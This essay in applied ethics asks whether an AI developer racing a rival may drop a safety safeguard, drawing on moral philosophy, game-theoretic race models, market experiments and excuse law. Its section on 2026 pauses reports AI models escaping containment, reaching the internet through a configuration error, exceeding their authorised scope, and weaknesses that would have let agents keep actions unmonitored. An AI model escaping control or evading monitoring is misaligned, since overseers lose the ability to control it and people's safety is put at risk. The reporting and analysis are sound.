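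If only the consequences count, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thinks he should refuse. He holds that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do because they held back. George has built his life partly around convictions such as his opposition to these weapons. Williams argues that requiring George to set those convictions aside whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences makes him a channel for other people's projects. He calls this an attack on George's *integrity*.

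George's case gives Firm A little support. The laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking it, whereas Firm A's early release adds a second dangerous model to the market without keeping Rival B's off it. The cases would be alike if one company's success in AI development shut the others out.

The colleague also wants George in the post because he will do the work slowly, whereas Firm A already has its place in the industry and proposes to speed up. Replaceability might justify a careful company in building powerful models, since a careless one could otherwise take its place, but it doesn't follow that the careful company may then drop its precautions. Oskar Schindler ran a munitions factory for Nazi Germany, and his conduct is admirable partly because the factory produced almost no usable shells.

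Williams's argument from integrity is also a weak objection to Firm A's conduct. A company, unlike its engineers, has no life to build around its convictions. An engineer who joined Firm A to make AI safer could refuse to work on the early release, even if a less careful colleague would take over. But Williams's argument is mainly about what morality can demand of George. It gives him a reason to refuse the job, and it is less clear that a chemist without his convictions would wrong anybody by accepting it.

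### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover took up the same excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), which also discusses a scientist offered work on weapons. He notes that the phrase can mean either that somebody else would do the act anyway or that the act itself contributes too little to count.

His best-known example is about people who each contribute a small part of a larger harm. A hundred bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans, so a hundred villagers go hungry. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm it helps to produce.

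When a developer spreads its risk across many people, each person's share can be too small to notice. Each person has only a 1 in 400 million chance of being hurt by Firm A's accident, but there is still a 2% chance of an accident with 1,000 victims.

Glover is more sympathetic to the thought that somebody else would do it. If that is true, the direct consequences give the scientist no reason to refuse, and he has to look at side effects. One person's refusal or agreement can make it easier for others to do the same, and Glover thinks such spirals may matter more than the act itself. He is wary of a stricter principle, which he names after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person must not let evil into the world through his own acts even if it will come in anyway. Someone who followed it without exception could let a great many people die to stay innocent.

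That last point supports Firm A's case. If waiting really would lead to more deaths, a board that waited to avoid doing wrong itself would have misplaced priorities.

### Complicity and publicity

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for a harm even when their own part made no difference to it. His central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not flown. Kutz holds each crew member accountable for what the crews did together because each intentionally took part.

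This applies better to people inside Firm A than to Firm A's relation to Rival B. An engineer who finishes the release, knowing that a colleague would otherwise do it, has joined a common project. The two companies share none, and each would be happy to see the other fail. Complicity also isn't always decisive, as Schindler's case suggests. If joining in is the only way to reduce a harm, the good it does can outweigh the complicity.

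Kant's publicity test, from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), is harder to pass. It holds that an act affecting other people's rights is wrong if the agent couldn't act on the same principle after announcing it. For example, someone who borrows money while planning not to repay it wouldn't get the loan if they told the lender their plan. Firm A's principle would be something like "we will leave out a safeguard whenever we judge that delay would help a more dangerous rival". Firm A could publish that, but the announcement might defeat its purpose. Rival B might prefer a hurried competitor to a careful one, and it would learn that it can get Firm A to drop safeguards by seeming reckless.

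Other companies could also use the principle, which is the risk Green's test identifies. If two companies each thought the other more dangerous, both could leave out their safeguards, unless an outside evaluator had to confirm each company's claim first.

### How the argument feeds the race

If two companies each cut corners because they fear what the other would do with the lead, each gives the other more reason to be afraid. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make this objection using an imaginary case about mistreating an AI rather than neglecting safety. A company, OpenMind, builds Emma, a working copy of a human brain that is probably conscious. To make her safe and useful, it deceives her, confines her and reshapes her values. The company says that treating her ethically would cause delays, allowing less ethical rivals to capture the market and treat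 such minds far worse.

Bradley and Saad answer that this reasoning is "perversely self-fulfilling". If every company acts on it, the competition gets fiercer and the fear behind it comes true, but there is much less to fear if they all ignore it. They also say that the front runner has a special burden to avoid contributing to such a race. They point to the many atrocities people have committed against outsiders for their own group's benefit as a reason to start out sceptical. But they concede that the argument's self-fulfilling character may not decisively refute it.

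Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the mechanism mathematically. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work people do, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, and *D* the cost of a catastrophe, which both players suffer whoever causes it. A player believes that its own system will be safe with probability *p* and its rival's with probability *r*. Its expected payoffs are:

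- if it deploys first, *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- if its rival deploys first, −(1 − *r*)*D*

The gain from going first is the difference, *pV* − *I* + *D*(*p* − *r*). If the player thinks both systems are equally safe, the last term is zero, and the size of the catastrophe, *D*, has no effect on the decision. The last term, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*, is the extra reason to go first that comes from believing oneself the safer developer. Tan calls this motive *benevolent preemption*.

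Even a small premium can change the decision. Suppose the prize is worth 5, deploying costs 10, and a catastrophe costs 1,000. A player that thinks both systems are 98% safe expects to lose 25.1 by going first and 20 by letting its rival go first, so it holds back. If it thinks its rival's system is only 97% safe, it expects to lose 30 by holding back, so it deploys, even though the prize is only half the cost of deploying. If its rival distrusts it to the same degree, the rival will also want to go first. Because the premium grows with *D*, the developers who think a catastrophe would be worst have the most reason to deploy first.

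Tan reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all defended moving fast by claiming that their own company is the more responsible choice, but at most one of the three can be the safest.

The model describes what players will do, not what they are permitted to do. It also compares going first only with letting the rival go first, leaving out the outcome in which both wait. In the example, that outcome involves no loss, and both players would prefer it. A real developer should therefore hesitate to treat Tan's result as a defence, especially as Tan presents the premium as a trap. The result also depends on there being a single prize. Firm A and Rival B could both sell their models for years, in which case going first would neither win everything nor keep the other's model out of use.

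In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question how much the winner would get. They write mainly about whether countries should race out of self-interest, but they think the same arguments undermine the moral case for racing. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

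They then revise two of the payoffs. They argue that a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including war and loss of control over AI, and leaves less time for safety research, so they cut the payoff to 1 when both sides race. They also doubt that a lone racer could dominate everyone else. A small lead in capability may not be enough, and others could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, so they reduce the lone racer's payoff to 3. With these changes, a side gains by racing only if its opponent also races. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, which nobody could measure.

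On these numbers, a side certain that its opponent would race would still do better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on that situation, which they call unrealistic because no opponent is certain to race and holding back makes an opponent less likely to. Their argument therefore doesn't cover Firm A in the example, where Rival B will release whatever happens. A real developer is rarely so sure of what its rival will do, and by acting as if it were, it may remove any chance that the rival would wait.

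They also denied in 2025 that countries were racing to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judge that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. This weakens the claim that a race between the two countries is inevitable, but not the claim that companies are racing, since leading developers plainly compete to release models first.

### The best replies for the developer

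Firm A can reply that the self-fulfilling objection shows what companies should do together, but not what one company should do on its own. If everyone in a burning theatre walked to the exits, everyone would get out. But a father who sees the whole audience running does no wrong by picking up his daughter and running too. Likewise, if Rival B's plans are fixed, Firm A can't end the race by ignoring it. This reply is good where the facts support it. But the father may not trample other people's children, so Firm A would still need figures showing that its own release made outsiders safer.

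If the figures did show that, Firm A could add that it isn't sacrificing anyone. The fire officer burns one person's barn to save other people's houses, but Firm A's accident and Rival B's might threaten the same people. If an early release by Firm A lowers each person's total risk, everyone has a reason to want it, like the passengers on the overloaded ferry. This seems to me the developer's best argument, and it would answer much of what defenders of rights say about using some people for the benefit of others. But it requires the risk to fall for each group. A release that made office workers safer and hospital patients less safe would still benefit one group at the other's expense.

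A careful developer may also do good by leading. Its methods can become standard in the industry, and governments may listen to it. This is roughly Anthropic's version of the argument. These benefits are real but hard to measure, and a developer that leads by dropping safeguards does not set the example it intends.

Saunders suggests ways to make such claims more believable. People with no money or power at stake should take part in the decision, and independent reviewers should check the case for it. The developer should also write down in advance what would make it stop. His model is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who joined the Manhattan Project for fear of a German atomic bomb and resigned once it was clear that Germany wouldn't build one. A firm that races only because of Rival B should be able to say what Rival B would have to do for the firm to slow down.

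The developer should also have tried something else first. Saunders thinks negotiation is worth attempting even when it will probably fail, because its downside is small compared with that of racing. Tan's model points to another option, sharing the prize. If the loser receives a share *S* of the winnings and both systems are equally safe, going first is worthwhile only when *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*). As *S* approaches one half, the prize needed to justify going first grows without limit.

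A simpler option is for Firm A to wait three months, finish its safeguard and give it to Rival B for free. If Rival B used the safeguard and its risk fell by nine tenths, as Firm A's would, the chance of at least one accident would drop to about 0.5%, compared with 4.94% if Firm A releases now. Rival B might refuse, and its model would be on sale in the meantime. Even so, a company that cares mainly about outsiders, rather than about its lead, would want to make the offer.

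### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Economists have tested how readily people act on the thought that someone else would cause the harm anyway. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech let people earn money by allowing a laboratory mouse to die. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, the mice were young and healthy but no longer of use to the laboratory, and participants first saw a picture of a mouse and a video of the killing. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted the death for €10 or less. Among sellers who each bargained with one buyer, 72% did so, as did 76% of sellers in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

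Falk connected the result to the excuse in a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), saying that traders in a large market can tell themselves that their own effect is negligible. Szech added that for goods with no moral significance, people behaved much the same in markets as they did alone.

Other economists doubt that the market was responsible. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, but after running further treatments they attributed it to repetition. Falk and Szech's traders had made their decision many times, while the people deciding alone had made it once. When both groups repeated the decision, the difference disappeared.

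The mouse markets were also a poor test of the excuse, because each person could trade only once. If a seller and a buyer both stayed out, one fewer mouse died. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman therefore varied how much people could trade. Each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. People could trade one unit in the first version and up to three in the second. In the third, the excuse was true, because any one trader could supply the whole market and nobody could save a donation by holding back.

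The researchers then looked at trades that earned almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. These were attempted by 16% of people in the single-unit market, 32% in the three-unit market, and 83% where anyone could replace anyone else. The result held in groups of people whose moral preferences were all close to the middle, so a few selfish traders were not the only cause. People also traded more when the researchers revealed information suggesting that more of the others would trade.

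Each of these traders was right that holding back alone would achieve nothing, yet together they cancelled donations that they could have saved. Firm A would make outsiders safer by waiting alone, so the traders' excuse does not apply to it.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, found a similar effect without a market. They put people in groups of eight, and all of the group's eight mice died if even one member chose the money. More people chose the money than when each decided alone about one mouse. To see why, suppose each of the other seven members has a 46% chance of choosing the money. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%, so a person who refuses saves on average only about a tenth of a mouse.

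A shared sense that an act is wrong may limit the excuse, but the evidence is mixed. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise have done so. In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir say only that their data are consistent with a clear norm having this effect.

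Ziegler and colleagues give a reason for the caution. They asked 1,022 participants about a person who takes €1 instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF, and 841 called it socially inappropriate. People disapproved of trading about equally in all three markets, including the one where 83% attempted the most harmful trades. So they had a norm against trading but broke it when they thought others would trade too. A norm against releasing models without major safeguards might therefore do little to stop a developer that has persuaded itself another would release one anyway, though it might hold back a developer that believes its restraint makes a difference.

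## How strong the pressure is and what restraint has cost

A developer that says "our rivals left us no choice" is partly making a factual claim, because most of its defence depends on it losing a great deal by holding back. If Firm A would lose only a little revenue and no influence by waiting three months, it has neither a lesser-evil justification nor much of an excuse.

There is decent evidence that competition makes firms less careful, but much less evidence that a firm that stayed careful would be ruined, or close to it. People often conflate the two claims. Most drivers may speed on a motorway where everyone else does, but that doesn't show that a driver who kept to the limit would come to harm.

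### A model of the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) work out what competing firms would do under a few assumptions. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. Being first is worth an enormous amount, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

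When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. One plausible reason is that a firm's safety work only matters if that firm wins. Its chance of winning falls from a half against one equal rival to a tenth against nine, so its safety work is more likely to be wasted.

Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI is worth 10 to the winner if it goes well, each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and anyone's AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 from building AGI, so it wouldn't. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −20. A firm that joins the race and wins half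 the time expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 20 = −16, which is better. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This could explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology, but it doesn't justify what they do. In the example, the firm gains 4 by joining, and all of that gain comes from its chance at the prize. Outsiders gain nothing from its joining, and in the full model they face more danger, because an extra competitor makes every firm hurry.

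Two other results matter to Firm A. The first is that when there are few competitors, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety. This gives limited support to a developer that says it needs revenue to pay for safety research. The second, which supports the developer's critics, is that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. The example excludes this possibility by stipulating that Rival B never responds to anything Firm A does.

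The model contains no data about real companies, so it can show the direction of the pressure but not its strength. A firm that moved 5% of its budget from safety to speed would fit the theory as well as one that abandoned safety altogether. The result also depends on how much being first matters.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) presents a model in which competition can either speed up or delay release. An advantage to being first can make firms release too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. If Rival B's model failed in its first month on sale, Firm A could learn from the failure without having caused it.

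### When competition doesn't erode safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the conditions for a "race to the bottom" on safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The race begins when one company cuts its safety work to move faster. Its rivals can then expect to finish further behind, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worth the risk.

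This reasoning holds only if being first brings an advantage, and in many markets it doesn't. A company that arrives later can build on the leader's research and has a better idea of what customers want and what regulators will demand. The race must also be fairly close, because the further ahead the leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A developer that claims a long lead therefore can't easily argue that it had no time for a safeguard.

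Another condition is that the company avoids paying for much of the harm its failures cause. Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, yet they don't generally compete by making their products less safe. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan (2025) uses a mathematical model of the race to AGI to derive how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again.

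Liability has a limit, though, because a company can't pay more than it has. Firm A's safeguard reduces the expected damage from a $10 billion accident by $180 million. If the firm were worth only $2 billion, the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $36 million. Insurance for the full $10 billion would close the gap, if an insurer would sell it.

Askell and colleagues thought AI companies had weaker incentives to be careful than companies in most industries, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and many of the people it might harm aren't customers. But they were deliberately examining pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage and companies care mostly about profit. They didn't believe that companies really do care mostly about profit, and they warned that treating them as if they do could be self-fulfilling.

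They also list five conditions under which companies cooperate more readily. Companies trust one another, all of them gain a lot by cooperating, all of them lose a lot when nobody does, cheating brings little advantage, and a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't. They call the last condition *low exposure*. Firm A is in effect claiming that its exposure is very high.

### An experiment with a race

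Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to run such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player played a company and chose in every round between safe development, which advanced it one step, and unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half. Each player earned 1 point a round if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

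A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had always chosen unsafe then faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionately lower for players who had chosen unsafe less often, and players who lost the race didn't face it.

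The rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe, 10% risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always unsafe, 60% risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always unsafe, 90% risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

In the 10% group, a player who stayed safe against an unsafe rival gave up more than nine tenths of what she could have earned by matching him. The game therefore makes lone restraint close to ruinous by design. It shows how people behave in that position, but not whether real developers are in it. From the second round on, players chose unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in the other two, so they still chose safe in about two rounds out of five.

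Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's appetite for gambling would affect her choices. The data supported neither prediction. Their main findings come from analyses they hadn't planned.

The clearest finding is that players tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. For a player who had just played safe in a roughly level race, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But in the analysis planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being less careful than others, the estimate was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

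The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just played safe, each step by which a player trailed raised her odds of choosing unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. A player needs two unsafe rounds against a safe rival to gain a one-step lead. The effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left each player's first choice out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those in front were more likely to choose unsafe again.

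Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how careful the same people would have been without one. The danger also fell on the winner's own earnings, whereas Firm A would be endangering outsiders, just as the people who traded away vaccine donations harmed others.

If players do respond to a rival's last move, this helps Firm A's critics as much as it helps Firm A, because a rival's care may make players more careful, just as its carelessness may make them less so.

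### Evidence from real companies

Car inspections in New York State show how competition can affect the way firms treat outsiders. The state licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that passes them may win repair work worth thousands of dollars a year, but passing a car that pollutes too much harms everyone who breathes the air.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the last, but the sixth still had an effect.

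Bennett and colleagues checked whether areas with many garages simply have cleaner cars, and concluded that differences between cars were very unlikely to explain the pattern. Leniency rose only with the number of garages that could take one another's customers. Competition also had a larger effect on tests that mechanics could easily rig. Mechanics can get an older car through a tailpipe test by making a temporary adjustment or testing a different car in its place, whereas newer cars have an onboard computer that records faults.

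New garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were the most likely to become lenient, while garages whose customers were unlikely to leave were less likely to do so. Competitive pressure probably varies among AI developers in the same way. If most of Firm A's revenue comes from hospitals on two-year contracts, a three-month delay will cost it much less than if its users can switch to Rival B in an afternoon.

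The garages had some special reasons to cheat. In many states the government fixes the price of an inspection, so garages there can't attract drivers by charging less. The state also struggled to catch offenders, and drivers wanted the garages to cheat. Firm A's customers may want its model sooner, but few want one that is more likely to cause an accident.

Bennett and colleagues also found that garages with more competitors were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, so honesty did lose them some business. Losing some customers is still much less serious than closing.

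Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. He uses "ethics suppression" to describe a company keeping its ethics reviewers while they lose their influence over decisions. For example, a company might shorten its release schedule until there's no time for a proper review, let reviewers object without giving them the power to stop anything, or spread responsibility over so many departments that nobody can insist on a delay.

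Frimpong concludes that greater competition can weaken ethical oversight even in companies with established safeguards. His study is better at describing how this might happen than at showing that competition causes it. All the companies he chose face intense competition, so he can't compare them with companies that don't. An ambitious chief executive or a badly designed committee could produce the same signs of weak oversight. Frimpong says that his design isn't meant to establish specific causal relationships. He also allows that some organisations keep strong ethical oversight under pressure, which would mean that pressure alone doesn't determine what a company does.

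### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers stopped some of their work for safety reasons. Alex Heath reported in TIME on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). An unreleased model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI halted deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well, for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

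Anthropic also suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI paused training its most advanced models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed this training on 1 October, now without internet access. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

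Also in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a finished model could cost far more than pausing training for a fortnight, because the company has already paid for the model and can't sell it. How much more depends on how many customers would have paid extra for it over the model they already had. Training and release are separate decisions, so we can't tell from the resumption on 1 October whether or when customers will get GPT-6.1 Astra.

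The known loss from the training pauses is therefore a few weeks. Their effect on revenue and rank is much harder to establish. A company's revenue can rise during a pause and still be lower than it would have been without one. Its rank depends largely on models it trained earlier, so a pause in August might not affect it until the following year.

The benefits of the September pause should count too. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws that it then fixed. One flaw, in a data compression tool called Brotli that many websites use, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. So the pause made some outsiders safer, including people who had never used an OpenAI product.

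Even so, the pause may have been too short. On 22 October, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. An 11-day pause that leaves such weaknesses in place sets a developer back only a little, partly because it does less than a safety duty may require.

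The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work without collapsing, which counts against any claim that competition makes every pause impossible. Anthropic suspended part of its training only six months after dropping its pledge to pause. The two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, since suspending some training environments for a few weeks is much less than stopping development.

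It is harder to infer from the pauses what a three-month delay for a safeguard would cost Firm A, because costs may not rise in proportion to time. A customer who would wait two weeks for a new model might sign a year's contract with Rival B if the wait were three months. If so, multiplying the cost of a two-week pause by six would badly underestimate the cost of a three-month one.

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at around the same time. A company that pauses alongside a rival is likely to lose fewer customers than one that pauses alone, so neither company's experience shows what Firm A would lose if Rival B carried on. The pauses do suggest that real rivals are less predictable than Rival B, and that a developer shouldn't assume its competitors will never stop.

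Both companies also chose when to pause and for how long. A developer that expected a pause to ruin it would probably not have paused, so the pauses we can observe are likely to be ones developers could afford. A developer that says its own position is worse can fairly point this out. But OpenAI's pauses came after its own models escaped. Continuing could have led to another escape, with lawsuits and lost customers, so a pause may have cost the company less than the delay suggests, or even saved it money.

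To measure the cost of restraint properly, we would need a similar developer that had the same kind of incident at the same time and carried on, but there is none. A firm that says restraint would ruin it therefore has to argue from its own circumstances, for instance by showing an independent auditor how long its cash would last and how many of its customers could leave within three months.

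## When pressure excuses a breach

Suppose an auditor confirms that Firm A would have run out of money before it finished the safeguard. If a company's survival can't outweigh a 2% chance of grave harm to strangers, the release was still wrong. But people might reasonably judge Firm A less harshly than a firm that skipped the safeguard to earn a little more.

The legal philosophy paper *Excuse, justification and collapse* opens with a similar case. A witness lies in court to clear a gangster because another gangster has threatened to slash her face. If a second witness told the same lie for £5,000, both would have done wrong, but most people would blame the first much less. Firm A would like to be compared with the first witness, but its critics think it is more like the second.

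### What makes something an excuse

Philosophers usually trace the modern discussion of excuses to J. L. Austin, who held in *A Plea for Excuses* (Austin 1961) that someone who offers an excuse denies being responsible for the act.

Austin also noticed that the same plea can excuse a small wrong but fail to excuse a grave one. In his example, a man who treads on a snail can plead that he did it inadvertently, but a man who treads on a baby can't, even if it's true, because he should have looked where he was going. Likewise, "we were hurrying to keep up with Rival B" might excuse a misprint in the user manual, but it's a poor answer to someone the model has injured.

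Many excuses apply when something goes wrong while a person is carrying out an innocent plan. Austin discusses the 1874 trial of an asylum attendant who had scalded a patient to death. A colleague's question had distracted him, and he turned on the hot tap by mistake. An engineer who uploaded the wrong version of Firm A's model at two in the morning could offer this kind of excuse. The board couldn't, because it planned to release the model without the safeguard.

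Firm A needs an excuse that can apply to people who knew what they were doing. The philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin offer one based on fairness. They argue that we should blame people fully only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. A small child lacks that opportunity because she can't yet control herself well enough. A normal adult can lack it because of his situation, for instance if kidnappers are holding his daughter. Firm A understands its duty, so it would have to argue that the market took away its fair opportunity to wait. Expense alone wouldn't show this. A driver who has to pay £900 for new brakes still has a fair opportunity not to drive a dangerous car.

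In *The Gist of Excuses* (1998), the British legal philosopher John Gardner proposed a different test, under which a person has an excuse if they lived up to the standards we are entitled to expect of someone in their position. If fire breaks out on a plane, we might excuse a passenger who pushes past others to reach the exit, but we expect more courage from the crew. Firm A's directors are more like the crew, because they sought control of a technology they knew could hurt people, and they have advisers and time to think. On Gardner's test, they have an excuse only if a board as steady as the job requires would also have given in.

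*Excuse, justification and collapse* develops a similar idea using two standards. The standard for wrongness is an ordinary reasonable person who counts everyone's interests equally and will bear a significant sacrifice to do right. The standard for blame is lower, because it allows for weaknesses we find sympathetic. Suppose a mobster threatens to beat up Janice's son unless she steals expensive equipment from the hospital where she works. The theft is wrong because it does more harm than the beating would. But Janice can't easily treat her son as just one person among many, and we wouldn't want parents to become good at that, so she deserves less blame than the harm alone would suggest, or none.

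We may want directors to be loyal to their staff, so a board that breaches a safety duty out of that loyalty might earn some allowance. It is harder to sympathise with a board that breaches one because it can't bear to lose its place in the market. We have little reason to encourage directors to care so much about their company's rank that they hardly consider strangers' safety.

When people do wrong, we can usually infer that they lacked a morally adequate intention. In *The Power of Excuses*, Sliwa (2019) argues that an excuse is a fact that blocks this inference. Suppose Jones stirs poison into Smith's tea, having every reason to think it is sugar. He has an excuse, because he only meant to sweeten the tea. But if he thinks the powder might be poison and doesn't check, he is risking Smith's life and has no excuse. Similarly, Firm A knows that its model has a 2% chance of causing a grave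 accident, and it has decided not to finish the work that would make the model safer.

An understandable motive wouldn't be enough to excuse a developer's breach. Sliwa mentions a student who cheats in an exam to avoid disappointing her parents. Her concern for them isn't wicked, but it doesn't excuse the cheating. Similarly, a board can be sincerely worried about its employees and still intend to put strangers in danger.

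On her account, a board that honestly thought early release would make people safer has a better claim to an excuse. She describes an overworked emergency doctor who has to choose quickly between two treatments for a stroke and picks the wrong one, because she gives slightly too much weight to survival and too little to quality of life. The doctor may have an excuse, because she was sensibly trying to do what was best for the patient. A board that had carefully compared its own risk with Rival B's and got the balance slightly wrong might have the same excuse. But that excuse would rest on the board's honest mistake, so a board that knew it was endangering people for revenue couldn't use it.

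Morgan (2025), in *The Power of Care*, argues that Sliwa asks for the wrong thing, because people can have an excuse even when their intention was neutral or bad. He thinks an excuse depends on whether they cared as they ought to. To judge Firm A by this test, we would look at what else it did, such as whether it started the safeguard early, tried to borrow money and warned the public. Those steps would be some evidence that it cared about the people it put at risk.

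### Whether calm people can have an excuse

Firm A's directors presumably met and voted, which makes the breach harder to excuse on Sliwa's account. She thinks duress and stress excuse people by making them lose self-control. They still intend to do the right thing, but that intention no longer controls what they do. Sliwa contrasts this with Austin's story of a diner at an Oxford college who takes two portions of ice cream when there is only one for each guest. He gives in to temptation calmly, without snatching or wolfing. A board that deliberates and votes for early release looks much more like the diner than like someone who has lost self-control.

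But *Excuse, justification and collapse* contains a good reply. Suppose someone threatens the family of a woman trained to control her fear. It would be arbitrary to refuse her an excuse that we would give to a neighbour who panicked under the same threat. If that is right, the board's calmness doesn't defeat Firm A's plea. The firm would still need to show that it faced something comparable to such a threat.

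### Duress

*Duress* is a defence for people who break the law because of a threat. In England, the main conditions are roughly these:

- The threat was of death or serious injury to the defendant, a close relative or someone for whom the defendant could reasonably feel responsible.
- The threat caused the defendant to commit the crime.
- A sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same.
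- The defendant had no reasonable way to escape, such as going to the police.
- The defendant hadn't voluntarily risked being threatened, for instance by joining a violent gang.

Even then, duress is no defence to murder. The American *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal laws that many states have drawn on, covers a wider range of physical threats, but it also excludes threats to property and reputation.

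The English case *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985) shows how the law separates danger from financial trouble. The defendant, who was heavily in debt, had imported cocaine and said that criminals had threatened to kill him and his family. The Court of Appeal held that only the threats of death or serious injury could support a defence of duress, though they didn't have to be his sole reason for acting.

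The line is drawn so high partly because we expect people to put up with most losses before they harm somebody else. There are also practical reasons. Hurd (1999), in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*, quotes the American legal scholar Kent Greenawalt on why the law asks what a person of reasonable firmness would do, even if the defendant was unusually timid. A test that considered only the defendant's own character would be hard for juries to apply, encourage people to exaggerate their weaknesses, and give those under strong temptation less reason to resist. The same problems arise with financial pressure. Most embezzlers need money, and a jury would have to decide how much debt was unbearable.

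Moral judgement can allow for degrees of blame where the law draws a sharp line. A man who steals from his employer because a blackmailer threatens to reveal an affair has no defence of duress, but we might blame him a little less than an ordinary thief. So Firm A can fail the legal test and still deserve somewhat less blame.

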